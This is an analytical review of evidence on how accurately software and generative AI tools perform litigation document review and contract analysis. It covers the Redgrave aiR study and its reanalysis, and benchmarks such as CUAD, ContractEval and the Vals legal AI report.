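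Recall averaged 20% across the 40 requests that Blair and Maron scored, ranging from 2.8% to 78.7%. The 20% is an upper limit, because the researchers did not count all the relevant documents in the collection. Precision averaged 79%, which may help explain the lawyers' confidence, because they saw only what the searches returned and most of it was relevant. When the lawyers ran five of the searches themselves, their recall was 15%, compared with 11% for the paralegals, a difference that could be due to chance.

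Nobody in that experiment read the whole collection, so it is better evidence of how badly people guess what a search has missed than of how well they read. For a baseline on reading, lawyers usually cite *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011). The paper reused data from the 2009 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual event run by a US government standards agency where research teams test search methods on the same material.

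The test that year used 836,165 emails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron and seven invented document requests. For each request, law students or professional document reviewers judged a sample of about 7,000 documents. The competing teams could appeal any judgment they disagreed with, and a senior lawyer decided the appeals. Grossman and Cormack treated the final decisions as correct and used them to score the reviewers' original judgments and the submissions of two teams, which together had covered five requests.

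| Subject of the request | Recall, with software | Recall, manual | Precision, with software | Precision, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Prepay" commodity deals | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
| Deals under an accounting rule | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| Destruction of documents | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
| Football and gambling | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
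| Average | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

The difference in average precision is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference in average recall is not statistically significant. Manual review had slightly or moderately higher recall on two of the five requests.

Many of the reviewers' mistakes were simple. Grossman and Cormack examined 211 responsive documents that professional reviewers had rejected on two of the requests. They judged that only 4% were debatable and that 65% were responsive on any reasonable reading, including an email whose sender planned to be "shredding" until 11 a.m. A reviewer had marked that email as unrelated to the destruction of documents.

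The comparison favours the software in some ways. Grossman and Cormack chose two of the eleven teams because they seemed most likely to show an advantage over manual review, and one was Cormack's own team from the University of Waterloo. The senior lawyer also reconsidered a judgment only if a competing team appealed it, and the reviewers had no equivalent way to challenge the teams. But the teams worked from less detailed guidance than the reviewers did.

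The Waterloo team used software to choose which documents people saw, but people looked at every document the team submitted and made the final decisions. The team's four requests took about 118 hours in total.

Generative AI review can remove that last human reading. In an early test, *Beyond the Bar*, staff at Relativity and Redgrave Data had GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo label documents in a live legal matter. They gave the models, both now long superseded, the kind of written review protocol that lawyers already use.

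### The Redgrave study

In June 2026 Robert Keeling and three colleagues at the law firm Redgrave LLP published *Generative AI for Complex Document Review*, a working paper that compares Relativity aiR with a conventional team using active learning. Both reviewed the same 45,004 documents, which came from the drug maker Mallinckrodt's collection of 1.4 million in a public archive of opioid industry records.

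The researchers chose a difficult definition of responsiveness. Keeling explains in *Results Are In* that a document had to contain evidence of compliance with, violation of, or reckless disregard of federal requirements on drug marketing and controlled substances. Mentioning opioids or sales activity was not enough, so a reader had to apply a legal rule to the contents.

The aiR review took about 18 hours of a lawyer's time. The lawyer wrote instructions, and the tool labelled every document. In the conventional review, 24 people spent about 1,123 hours over seven business days coding documents that Relativity's active-learning software selected. Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) reports that the reviewers, whom Cimplifi supplied, did not know they were part of a study. They therefore had no reason to work harder or more carefully than usual.

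A subject-matter expert then judged a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either set of labels, and found 73 responsive. His decisions served as the reference for both reviews. The first three rows of the table below are counts calculated from the published percentages.

| In the sample of 1,000 | aiR | Active learning with 24 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Documents marked responsive | 224 | 120 |
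| Of those, responsive according to the expert | 64 | 47 |
| Responsive documents missed | 9 | 26 |
| Recall (95% interval) | 87.7% (77.9–94.2%) | 64.4% (52.3–75.3%) |
| Precision (95% interval) | 28.6% (22.8–35.0%) | 39.2% (30.4–48.4%) |
| Elusion | 1% | 3% |
| Human hours for the whole review | 18 | 1,123 |

The two recall intervals do not overlap, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap. However, the intervals account only for sampling error and assume that the expert was right about all 1,000 documents. According to Cameron, the researchers also counted close calls against aiR.

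aiR found 17 more responsive documents than the human team and marked 87 more non-responsive ones. Keeling acknowledges this cost and argues that a wider net is often worth it when a missed document could change the case. The cost also affects the comparison of hours. Across the whole collection, aiR would have marked about 10,000 documents, some 7,200 of them not responsive by the expert's standard. A firm that wanted people to read all 10,000 before handing them over would need roughly 330 more hours at the human team's pace. The total would still be less than a third of 1,123 hours, but the advertised saving of 98% depends on sending out the documents without that reading.

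### How the team's own check reported 100% recall

The human team's elusion test had put its recall at 100%, against 64% in the expert's sample. Both calculations were correct.

1. The software ranked the documents, and the reviewers read 34,409 of them and coded each one responsive or not responsive. They left the other 10,595 in a discard pile.
2. To find out what the review had missed, the team sampled the discard pile. It found no responsive documents there.
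3. With no missed documents in the sample, the recall formula gives 100%, however many responsive documents the reviewers had found.
4. The reviewers had also read some responsive documents and wrongly rejected them. Those documents were outside the discard pile, so only the expert's sample, which came from the entire collection, could count them.

Later figures from Cormack and Grossman show what happened to the expert's 73 responsive documents. The software passed about 71 to the reviewers, who accepted 47 and rejected about 24. It discarded only about 2. The team's check of the discard pile was nearly right, but most of the losses came from the reviewers' rejections.

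ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* reproduces a Redgrave passage that gives much the same explanation. According to the passage, the 64% reflects the reviewers, the vendor's quality control and how the team calibrated its decisions, and is not a property of the algorithm. A note inserted into the quotation mistakenly attributes the figure to aiR.

A reviewer's mistake can also spread, because active-learning software trains on each decision as if it were correct. If reviewers keep rejecting a certain kind of responsive document, the software may rank similar documents lower. This seems to have done little harm here, since the reviewers read more than three quarters of the collection. It could matter much more in a review that stops after 5% of a large collection. Someone with the same misunderstanding might also reject the same kind of document in the elusion sample.

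Some courts already require a broader check. According to an ACEDS article, a magistrate judge in the *Insulin Pricing* litigation rejected a defendant's plan based on an elusion sample alone in April 2025 and ordered sampling from the full set of documents. The court in the *Uber* passenger assault litigation issued a similar order. Douglas Forrest, who wrote the article, has advised plaintiffs' lawyers in both cases.

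### What happened when the expert saw the AI's reasoning

After the expert finished his blind review, the researchers had him review again the 151 documents that he had marked not responsive and aiR had marked responsive. This time he could see aiR's rationale and citations. He changed 10 documents to responsive and 6 to borderline, and left the other 135 as not responsive.

Keeling presents this as evidence that the tool can help an expert find documents he has overlooked, and points out that the expert usually did not defer to it. Cameron, however, concludes that if those ten changes were right, the expert had originally missed at least 10 of 83 responsive documents (12%), and the study had measured aiR against an incomplete answer key.

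The true figure could be higher, because the researchers had the expert reconsider only one kind of disagreement. He did not revisit the roughly 770 sampled documents that both he and aiR had rejected. No one used aiR's reasoning to challenge his decisions to mark documents responsive, some of which he might have reversed.

This selection also meant that every change to "responsive" would improve the tool's score. The ten changes would raise aiR's recall from 88% to 89% and its precision from 29% to 33%. The human team's recall would be between 57% and 69%, depending on how many of the ten documents its reviewers had marked responsive. Redgrave rightly kept the expert's blind decisions for its headline figures.

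The experiment also cannot show why the expert changed his mind on 10 of the 151 documents. The tool may have directed him to a passage he had missed, or it may have given a fluent argument for a wrong answer. He may also have reached a different view on a second reading, as the Virginia archivist often did when he judged the same emails twice. His 135 refusals show that he was not accepting everything, but the 10 changes could still have been wrong.

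To separate these explanations, researchers would need comparisons that this study lacked. The expert could reread some disputed documents without any rationale, which would show how often he changes his mind unaided. For others, the researchers could give him an equally polished argument for the opposite label. If he accepted those arguments just as often, persuasion would be the better explanation. A separate expert, unaware of the tool's labels and the first expert's decisions, could then judge whether the changes were improvements. Cameron recommends both the opposite-label test and the independent expert.

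Cameron goes too far, though, in saying that the study showed automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, "happening in real conditions", because the study's design cannot prove either correction or bias. His practical concern is still reasonable, because the Redgrave paper suggests using the tool this way, showing the AI's reasoning to the person who is meant to check it.

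### Cormack and Grossman's reanalysis

Redgrave gave its data to Cormack and Grossman, who published a reanalysis in October 2026. They accept the study's figures but argue that comparing 88% with 64% is unfair because the two processes had different tasks.

In the conventional review, a document counted as found only if the software selected it and a human reviewer then coded it responsive. Cormack and Grossman call this a filtered process. The aiR review was unfiltered because the tool's label was final. Cormack and Grossman recalculated recall for each tool with and without the human filter.

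| Who makes the final decision | Recall, aiR | Recall, active learning |
|---|---|---|
| The software | 88% | 97.2% |
| The human reviewers, after the software | 59.5% | 64% |

Redgrave's headline finding that aiR outperformed active learning comes from comparing aiR without the human filter to active learning with it. When both tools have the filter, or neither does, aiR does not outperform active learning.

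The 97.2% figure needs caution because it counts as responsive every document that the active-learning software showed reviewers, which was three quarters of the collection. By the expert's standard, only about 9% of those documents were responsive, against 29% for aiR. No firm would normally hand over such a set, and Cormack and Grossman say that this use of active learning would probably cost too much. It is more useful to compare results at similar levels of effort or output. Cormack and Grossman plotted how many responsive documents each method had found at each point in its ranking, and report that the curves come within the sampling error of aiR's results.

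If a firm supervised aiR by having these reviewers check its selections and withhold the ones they thought non-responsive, recall against the expert would fall from 88% to about 60%. The reviewers would presumably also remove many of the tool's false alarms.

In 2020, Keeling and other colleagues published data which they said showed that lawyers' review significantly improves the quality of a production. Grossman and Cormack replied in *Reaffirming the Superiority* that human screening after predictive coding raises precision at the expense of recall, and they alleged a material error in the 2020 article. In *Humans Against the Machines*, Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues denied the error. The 2026 data fit the pattern Grossman and Cormack described, since the human team had higher precision than aiR but lower recall.

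The reviewers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered responsive, while he rejected 61% of those that they considered responsive. Cormack and Grossman argue that aiR's higher recall may mean only that the person who wrote its instructions interpreted the request more like the expert did. They measured agreement by overlap, where 1 means identical selections.

| Compared with the expert | Overlap |
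|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.322 |
| aiR, including documents it labelled marginal | 0.275 |
| aiR, without those documents | 0.421 |

The reported 88% recall comes from aiR's wider setting, which agreed with the expert less than the human reviewers did, while its stricter setting agreed with him more. Whether aiR looks better than the human reviewers therefore depends on the setting and the measure.

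Cormack and Grossman are right that a similar understanding of the request could produce the gap, but that might itself be a practical advantage. A senior lawyer can write one set of instructions and have software apply it to every document, whereas 24 people have to learn the same briefing and follow it for a week. The study involved only one set of instructions and one team, so it does not show whether the benefit came from the technology or from one well-informed author. Redgrave has kept the instructions confidential, so nobody else can try them with another tool or give them to another group of reviewers.

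Cormack and Grossman also tested an older method, Scalable Continuous Active Learning (S-CAL), which they had published in 2016. It learns from a fixed number of human decisions, then ranks the whole collection without people reading any more documents. They trained it on the human team's coding of 2,000 documents, none of them from the expert's sample, and repeated the procedure 20 times with different training documents.

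On average, S-CAL roughly matched aiR at both of its settings. S-CAL could also continue down the ranking past 90% recall and eventually reach 100%, which aiR never did. Converting the documents to numerical form took less than an hour, and training and running S-CAL then took eight seconds on ordinary hardware.

S-CAL's overlap with the expert was 0.361, slightly higher than that of the reviewers whose decisions it had learned from. A plausible reason is that a tired reviewer's random mistakes form no consistent pattern, so software that learns from many decisions may not reproduce all of them. It would still reproduce any misunderstanding that the reviewers shared.

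The method needs more human work than aiR did. At the team's average pace, coding 2,000 documents would take about 65 hours, against 18 for aiR. The full costs cannot be compared because Relativity would not tell Cormack and Grossman how much use a subscription covers or what it charges for extra use. If a lawyer's time is the main expense, aiR may be cheaper on a collection of this size.

Cormack and Grossman also question Keeling's explanation for aiR's low precision, which is that precision tends to be low when responsive documents are rare, as they were here at about 7%. They reply that responsive documents were even rarer in the TREC collection, at 0.3% to 1.5%, yet the software-assisted teams there achieved much higher precision. Their precision ranged from 69% to 91% on the five requests in the 2011 comparison. Comparing aiR with those teams somewhat favors the older methods, because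 at Waterloo a person had checked every document before the team submitted it. Cormack and Grossman's stronger point is that if rarity does lower precision, aiR could do worse on the full Mallinckrodt collection, where responsive documents may be scarcer.

The choice of documents creates another uncertainty. Before the Redgrave study, Grossman, Cormack and the lawyer Jason Baron asked in the National Law Review whether language models that are good at reproducing general knowledge could also answer questions that depend on the names, dates and filings of a particular case. The opioid litigation is a poor test of this because the press has covered it for years, and aiR's underlying model may have learned about it in training, which would be an advantage S-CAL did not have. Documents from an obscure contract dispute would be a better test.

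Cormack and Grossman developed the method that did so well, and they ran it after Redgrave had published its findings. However, they started from publicly available code that they had used in the 2015 and 2016 TREC experiments, which left less room to tailor the method to this collection. The reanalysis also uses the same single case and the same expert as the original.

Redgrave does not appear to have published a reply. Some of the disagreement is narrower than the headlines suggest, since Redgrave had already said that the 64% described the whole human workflow. Cormack and Grossman conclude that aiR is comparable to conventional managed review, which courts and lawyers widely accept, and reject only the claim that it is superior. On either account, one lawyer with a language model did about as well as 24 reviewers in far less time. According to the reanalysis, a much older method might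 have achieved most of that time saving.

### Sorting documents by issue

Keeling, Mangum and colleagues had also tested aiR on a company's own documents in *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*. They compared the tool's labels with those of the human reviewers on a sample of 1,600 documents from a past legal matter. The version published in spring 2026 gives recall of 83.9% and precision of 84.7%. An excerpt released before publication gave higher recall, 89%, and precision of 85%.

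This comparison used the human reviewers' own coding as the reference, so it measures how well aiR reproduced their review and cannot show whether either was better. If aiR found a responsive document that the reviewers had missed, the comparison would count that as an error by aiR, and a responsive document that both missed would not count at all. Precision was 85% here but 29% in the Redgrave study, which shows how little the results from one matter can predict about another, even with the same tool.

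aiR was less reliable at issue coding, in which a reader tags each document with the legal or factual questions it bears on. Lawyers use these tags to prepare witnesses and build their arguments. Keeling and colleagues report mixed results that often depended on the nuances of the issue. Performance also varied by document type.

The same tool had similar difficulties in another test. *Practical Testing for Effectively Organizing Documents with GenAI Review* (Emory, 2025) describes starting with 7,100 documents that a previous review had tagged with one broad issue. Emory now needed a narrower set, and many of the tagged documents were no longer relevant. The tool handled some topics better than others. According to eDiscovery Today's *Effectively Organizing Documents with GenAI* (2025), the team added ordinary searches for one issue, and had to both narrow and supplement the tool's results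 for two others. Emory warns that writing and testing instructions can take considerable work, particularly for several issues.

Errors in issue tagging are more serious than they may seem from the high scores on responsiveness. A document with the wrong issue tag can reach the other side on time but never reach the lawyer preparing the relevant witness. Unlike missing a responsive document, this error harms the party that used the tool.

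### Who supplied the tools and published the results

Relativity made both aiR and the active-learning software in the Redgrave study, so either result would have favoured one of its products, but it has much more to gain from aiR, the newer one. It advertises the report on its download page, *Putting Gen AI to the Test*, with the promise of a "98% Reduction in Review Hours", and published Keeling's own summary on its blog. eDiscovery Today's *5 Lessons from an Independent Study of aiR for Review* (2026) repeated much of that summary and disclosed that Relativity sponsors the site. Cimplifi, which calls itself a neutral participant, sells AI-enabled review services.

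The figures may still be right. Redgrave was more open than vendors usually are about their accuracy claims. It reported the tool's lower precision and the expert's changes of mind, and gave its data to two researchers who were likely to criticise the study. But readers who see only the marketing page would not learn that human reviewers had a veto in only one of the two processes compared.

Blair described similar pressures in the 1980s. IBM had said that its internal studies of STAIRS showed recall of 80% to 90%, and it was trying to sell the system to more law firms. The company being sued was using STAIRS in other lawsuits and wanted its opponents to believe that it had excellent control of its documents. Everyone involved would have preferred a good result, but Blair and Maron reported recall of 20%.

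TREC partly solved this problem by having a public body set the task and competing teams attempt it. Generative AI review has no equivalent. In Cameron's *Legalweek's GenAI mock courtroom may be the warning nobody heeded*, Grossman complains that the profession has started using these tools without first testing them independently.

### Labels, but not summaries or chronologies

Every result in the Redgrave study is a yes-or-no label. Cameron points out that the researchers did not test summaries, chronologies, privilege log entries or case narratives, although lawyers already use AI for all of these and the same software licence often includes them. He accepts that the study provides solid evidence for classification, but objects to *Better Than TAR. Nearly Expert*, the article in which the Redgrave team presented its findings to a wider legal audience. In his view, the study shows that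 AI can be better at TAR than one conventional team, which is a smaller claim than the title makes.

Cameron had made a related argument in March 2026, after a mock hearing at the Legalweek conference. Andrew Peck, the former judge whose ruling in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis* was the first to approve TAR, played the judge and accepted aiR because of its recall and precision. Cameron objected that those figures measure retrieval but do not test interpretation. They do not measure whether a summary is faithful, or whether the tool has made one witness look more important than another.

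The line between the two is less clear than he suggests. To label a Mallinckrodt document correctly, a reader had to decide whether it showed reckless disregard of federal rules, which takes interpretation. The task was measurable because the answer had to be yes or no. The expert could answer the same question himself, and the researchers could count the disagreements. They did not need to judge the reasoning behind each label, although a tool can reach the right label for a bad reason.

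A chronology has no such fixed set of answers, and citations are only a partial check. Cameron quotes Grossman's warning that a citation shows that the tool looked at the right document, but not that it understood the document correctly.

A comparable test for these outputs is probably possible, although Cameron says there is no clear way to build one. Two lawyers could read a few hundred documents, independently list the events that matter and settle their differences before seeing the tool's chronology. Researchers could then count how many of those events the chronology included and how many it got wrong. The lawyers would still disagree about what belongs on the list, as they do about responsiveness, and preparing the list would take far longer than coding 1,000 documents.

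## Tests of AI on contracts and deal documents

Tests of contract reading start with an agreed list of what the model should find, which a chronology lacks. People first mark every clause of certain types in a contract, or insert errors and record where they put them. Researchers then give the model the contract and count how many of those clauses or errors it reports.

Many of these tests reuse *CUAD* (2021), in which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published 510 commercial contracts with 13,101 labelled clauses. The labels cover 41 types of clause, such as governing law, exclusivity and caps on liability. The contracts come from companies' public filings with the US securities regulator.

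### How often models miss a clause that is there

*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on the 102 contracts in CUAD's test set. It gave each model a whole contract and questions such as whether one party can terminate if the other changes owner. Each model was told to act as a junior legal assistant, copy out the sentences that answered the question, and reply "no related clause" if it found none. "No related clause" was the correct answer to about 70% of the questions.

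The scoring was strict, because a model got credit only if its extract covered the whole passage that the annotators had labelled. Liu and colleagues combined precision and recall into a single score called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 scored highest, at 0.644 and 0.641 out of 1. Liu and colleagues also measured how often each model replied "no related clause" when the contract contained one. They call this "laziness", although the figure cannot show why a model missed the clause.

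The first column of figures below gives that rate. The other columns are estimates derived from F1 and F2 (a similar score that gives recall more weight), assuming both scores pool all the questions.

| Model | Clause present: replied "no related clause" | Clause present: returned incomplete or wrong text | Clause present: found all of it | No clause: returned text anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.1% | 23% | 69% | 20% |
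| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.5% | 35% | 62% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 1.1% | 28% | 71% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0% | 69% | 31% | 84% |
| Qwen3 8B AWQ | 30.6% | 34% | 35% | 6% |

Gemini wrongly marked far fewer clauses as absent than GPT-4.1 did, but it returned more than twice as many irrelevant extracts. If a deal team asked all 41 questions about 300 similar contracts, GPT-4.1 would wrongly mark about 260 clauses as absent and return about 1,700 irrelevant extracts. Gemini would wrongly mark only about 40 as absent, but lawyers would have to dismiss more than 4,000 irrelevant extracts.

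Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, never wrongly replied "no related clause". The estimates suggest this is because it seldom gave that reply at all, though Liu and colleagues call the result impressive.

An incomplete extract is usually less dangerous than a missing one, because a lawyer who turns to that page of the contract will see the rest of the clause. But someone working only from a spreadsheet of extracts might see a termination right but not the next sentence, which limits it.

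The averages also hide large differences between types of clause. GPT-4.1 mini scored around 0.9 on governing law, which most contracts state in a standard sentence. It scored close to zero on clauses a buyer would care much more about: uncapped liability, joint ownership of intellectual property and the notice needed to stop a renewal.

Scores on rare clauses may rest on very few examples. In *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, Tekin (2026) counted how many of the 102 test contracts contain each type of clause. Only nine of the 41 types are present in at least 30 contracts and absent from at least 30, and source code escrow appears in just one. Even 30 examples leave a lot of uncertainty. A model that finds 27 of 30 clauses has a measured recall of 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 74% to 96%.

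Tekin also ran an older, much smaller language model, with cut-offs meant to find 90% of the labelled passages. It found 82% and returned more than 30,000 extracts, about 300 per contract. Only a fifth of the extracts matched a labelled passage.

Newer models have since replaced those that scored highest in ContractEval, and updated scores do not appear to be public. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker et al., 2026), a report on a model built at Thomson Reuters, tests several models on CUAD, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8. But in its version of the task, the model only has to say whether a single clause is of a given type, which leaves out the hardest part of the job, finding the clause in a long contract.

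### Finding errors in the drafting

Scrubbing is the final check for drafting errors that lawyers give a contract before the parties sign it. *ContractScrub* (Bang, Fielding and colleagues, 2026) introduced the first test of how well models do this. Nine lawyers, each with at least eight years in practice, recorded the existing errors in 44 contracts from CUAD and inserted others to balance the error categories.

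The model receives a contract and one of nine categories, and must list every instance with its location. One category asks only for the contract's defined terms. The other eight are types of error, including:

- capitalised terms that the contract never defines
- defined terms that have lost their capital letters
- references to the wrong party
- references to the wrong section

Some of these errors are cosmetic, but others change the terms of the deal. For example, if a liability cap applies to claims under section 9.1 when the drafter meant 10.1, it limits the wrong claims.

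The main score is recall, the share of errors a model finds, averaged so that each category counts equally. Bang and colleagues chose it because a lawyer can quickly dismiss a false alarm but cannot correct an error that nobody flagged. In their original test, only one model scored above 60%. Chen and colleagues later reported 65.4% for GPT-5.4, 61.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, 59.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 51.1% for Claude Sonnet 5. Even the best of these models missed about a third of the errors in an average category. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since.

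Thomson Reuters sells legal AI, and its staff built both the test and one of the models tested. That model scored 56.3%, behind three competitors, so the test shows no obvious sign of favouring it. Each model was scored against a careful answer key, and a single lawyer checking the same contract under a deadline would also miss some errors.

Planting errors in contracts by hand is slow, so Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Better Call CLAUSE*, used AI models to produce more than 7,500 altered contracts in ten categories. Some alterations remove a term that the contract needs. These errors are particularly difficult because there is no faulty sentence to point to. *Better Call CLAUSE* cites a construction dispute, *Perini v. Greate Bay*, in which the contract lacked a waiver of consequential damages and the contractor's liability came to $14.5 million, over twenty times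 its fee.

Their results also show why recall alone is not enough. Gemini 2.5 Flash detected more than 90% of the altered CUAD contracts in every category. But it classified only half of all the documents correctly, because it also flagged nearly all of the unaltered ones. They tested only older models, and newer ones have since surpassed all of them.

A big advantage of planted errors is that testers know where they are. Three language-technology specialists who checked a quarter of the CLAUSE alterations agreed almost perfectly, whereas lawyers judging relevance often disagree. But planted errors may not resemble the ones that busy drafters make. According to *ContraVis* (2026), no public benchmark contains naturally occurring contradictions within contracts, so its evaluation used artificial ones.

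There is some evidence that skill at finding planted problems does not carry over to ordinary review. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) describes an open model for Japanese law whose training material included 322 sound clauses with one-sided terms planted in them, such as unlimited liability for one party. Learning to spot these terms did not help the model with checklists based on commentary to Japanese government model contracts. The checklists covered matters such as how a clause would affect a start-up's later sale or stock-market listing.

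Every open model tested covered between 17% and 27% of the points on those checklists, while Anthropic's Opus covered 47.5%. The test had only 93 items, but the distinction is important for deal work because even a balanced term can be a serious problem for a particular buyer.

### The missed most-favoured-nation clause

A most-favoured-nation (MFN) clause entitles one party to terms at least as good as the other party gives anyone else. Such clauses worry buyers because they can still apply after an acquisition. In a test that the benchmarking company Vals AI published in February 2025, three of four legal AI tools missed an MFN clause.

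The Vals report compared the tools with lawyers on seven tasks. In data extraction, Harvey scored 75.1% and the lawyers 71.1%, and the average for all participants was 70.5%, according to Vals AI's *Harvey Assistant* (2025). The first two scores have margins of error of about three points, so Harvey and the lawyers were roughly level.

Noah Waisberg, a former deal lawyer, looked at one question behind those averages in *‘Missed-MFN-Gate’ and AI Contract Review*. It concerned a 79-page services agreement with a supplier called GlobalLogic, which had to give its client access to staff on terms "no less favorable than what it provides any other customer". Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel and the human lawyer found the clause, but Harvey, vLex's Vincent AI and Vecflow's Oliver missed it.

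This promise could prevent a company that bought GlobalLogic from reserving the best engineers for its own projects. If the buyer's lawyers had relied on one of those three tools, they would not have learned of the promise from its answer. Harvey's average score on extraction was slightly higher than the lawyers', but it missed something a lawyer found, so one can infer little about a single clause from an average.

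Waisberg could not try the three tools himself, so he tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on the same contract. It could not open the files. It reported no MFN clause both when he gave it a link to the contract and when he pasted in the text. Later that day, the same prompts produced a reply that quoted the sentence, along with several irrelevant provisions. The reply described the sentence as the closest thing to an MFN clause in the agreement but still concluded that there was no explicit one.

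That conclusion is at least arguable. CUAD's definition of an MFN clause covers better terms on the sale or licensing of technology, goods or services, while this sentence is about access to staff. Waisberg considers it a fairly standard example, but another lawyer might classify it differently. The buyer would want to see it either way, so quoting it with a doubtful label is much better than reporting nothing.

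The case shows that this kind of omission can happen, but it gives almost no evidence of how often. With one attempt per tool, the 95% interval for the failure rate on similar clauses is 2.5% to 100% for a tool that failed and 0% to 97.5% for CoCounsel, which succeeded. The three failures may share a cause, such as the same underlying model or the wording of the clause. Waisberg also picked this question out of 30 because its result was surprising.

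Waisberg acknowledges that the test covered one question on one document. He is also chief executive of Zuva, which sells a competing tool. He reports that Zuva found the clause in every version of the file he tried, but he already knew the answer, and trying several versions of the same contract still tests only one clause.

One commenter suggested that messy formatting had caused the failures. Waisberg removed the footers and tried GPT-4o again, but it still missed the clause at first. Legal IT Insider's *vLex and Vecflow give their key takeaways on Vals AI GenAI benchmarking* published comments from two of the vendors before his criticism. vLex said then that its tool had matched or beaten lawyers on four of five key tasks. The three vendors do not appear to have replied publicly about the clause, although the site that published Waisberg's article offered to print responses.

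Vals AI published a later round in October 2025, a legal research test of 200 questions about US law that did not repeat the contract tasks. Its *Industry Reports* lists Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT as the participants.

Vendors can also keep poor results from being published. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that LexisNexis withdrew from the sections covered in the first report. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part in the second round and then declined to have its results published. The published averages may therefore overstate how well the industry's tools perform.

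Some vendors run their own tests instead. In Harvey's *Contract Intelligence Benchmark*, outside lawyers and Harvey's product answered the same questions about a set of contracts. Harvey's legal staff then decided who was right when the answers differed, and checked a sample of the answers that agreed. This is a sensible way to catch the lawyers' mistakes, but the results would be more convincing if people outside the company settled the differences without knowing which answer came from the product.

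### How LEXI guards against errors

LEXI, the due diligence system that Fraunhofer IAIS is developing with the law firm GÖRG, has several safeguards against such mistakes. Hübers and colleagues tell the model to answer "not found" rather than guess, because a model is more likely to invent an answer if it has to give one.

A "not found" answer can still be wrong. LEXI divides long documents into overlapping sections, has the model read each one separately, and then uses another model call to combine the results into one answer. Shorter sections should make clauses easier to notice, and the overlap helps keep sentences that cross a page break intact. But the system could still omit a clause when it combines a correct answer from one section with "not found" from all the others.

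For positive answers, LEXI checks that each quotation appears in the document, although a match does not prove that the model understood it. Hübers and colleagues do not rely on good answers alone because of an earlier test on questions about regulations. In that test, a model given no source text scored nearly as well on an automatic quality measure as a system that could look up the relevant passages, but the model cited nothing and misstated some of the obligations.

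Lawyers have to approve every finding before it enters the report, and the drafting software may not change their risk ratings. This protects well against invented facts but less well against omissions, since a "not found" answer comes with nothing to check.

Hübers and colleagues tested how well LEXI sorts documents, using two data rooms of 76 and 73 documents from real German deals. The table shows how often the model's first choice matched the main label in the reference, and how often that label was among its top three choices. Each figure is the average of two runs.

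| Model | Deal 1, first choice | Deal 1, top three | Deal 2, first choice | Deal 2, top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 84.2% | 98.7% | 90.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 98.1% | 98.7% | 95.2% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, reasoning off | 66.5% | 89.5% | 72.6% | 80.2% |

Letting GPT-5.4 reason before answering clearly improved its labeling, but it made the alternative labels less useful for catching mistakes. Without reasoning, when the model's first choice was wrong in the first deal, the correct label was usually among the alternatives, so a lawyer could select it. With reasoning, the model misfiled few documents, but for most of those the correct label was not in its top three. LEXI can apply a single clear label directly, and it points lawyers to documents with several plausible labels, so they may give a confident mistake little scrutiny.

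The evidence on extraction is much thinner. A human expert compared 41 answers from GPT-5.4 and its mini version with reference answers, and all 41 matched. By the rule of three, the true error rate could still be as high as about 7%. If a deal team asked ten questions about each of 1,000 documents, up to about 700 of the 10,000 answers could be wrong.

The expert also did not check whether the quotations supported the answers. Hübers and colleagues say the sample is too small for a reliable estimate. They have not formally tested the report stage or measured how often lawyers catch the model's mistakes, which the design depends on.

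### Errors that only appear across documents

Most contract tests treat each contract as complete. In a data room, the answer to a question often depends on several documents.

Suppose a supply agreement requires the customer's consent to a change of ownership, and a later amendment removes that requirement. A model that reads only the original will quote the consent clause accurately, and a test like ContractEval would mark it correct. The buyer might then spend weeks seeking a consent it does not need. Missing an amendment that added the requirement would be worse, because nothing in the original would indicate it.

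The amendment may be in the data room under an unhelpful name, perhaps in a folder of correspondence. LEXI cannot yet match amendments to the agreements they change, although Hübers and colleagues plan to add this. They also plan for LEXI to detect duplicates and different versions of a document, and to trace ownership through a series of transfers so that lawyers can see any gaps.

A missing document is an even harder problem. If a loan agreement refers to a guarantee that the seller never uploaded, a model can answer every question about the loan correctly and the buyer still won't know what the guarantee says. To notice the gap, someone has to list the documents that the contracts mention and check whether each is in the data room. Software could do much of this, but the list would still omit a side letter that no other document mentions. Unreadable files are a simpler problem, and LEXI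 labels them separately so that lawyers know nobody has read them.

Chen and colleagues write that none of the public legal benchmarks they used tests a model's ability to find and combine information across a large, live collection of documents. Thomson Reuters therefore built a private test with 392 questions about 7,324 documents. The system has to select the relevant documents and passages, then write an answer. One question is whether a company that acquires the customer can take over an agreement without the provider's consent.

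This test is much closer to due diligence than a test on single contracts. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored about 79% in its category, but that figure is an average that includes another test, on legal sources. An AI model did the grading, and nobody outside the company can repeat the test. A buyer therefore cannot tell from the score how often a model would miss an amendment.

### Why there is little evidence from real deals

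LEXI's sorting test is a rare published test on documents from actual transactions. It did not check whether the buyer in either deal later found a problem that the system had missed. Surveys such as the one by SS&C Intralinks record dealmakers' experiences of AI errors but do not provide error rates.

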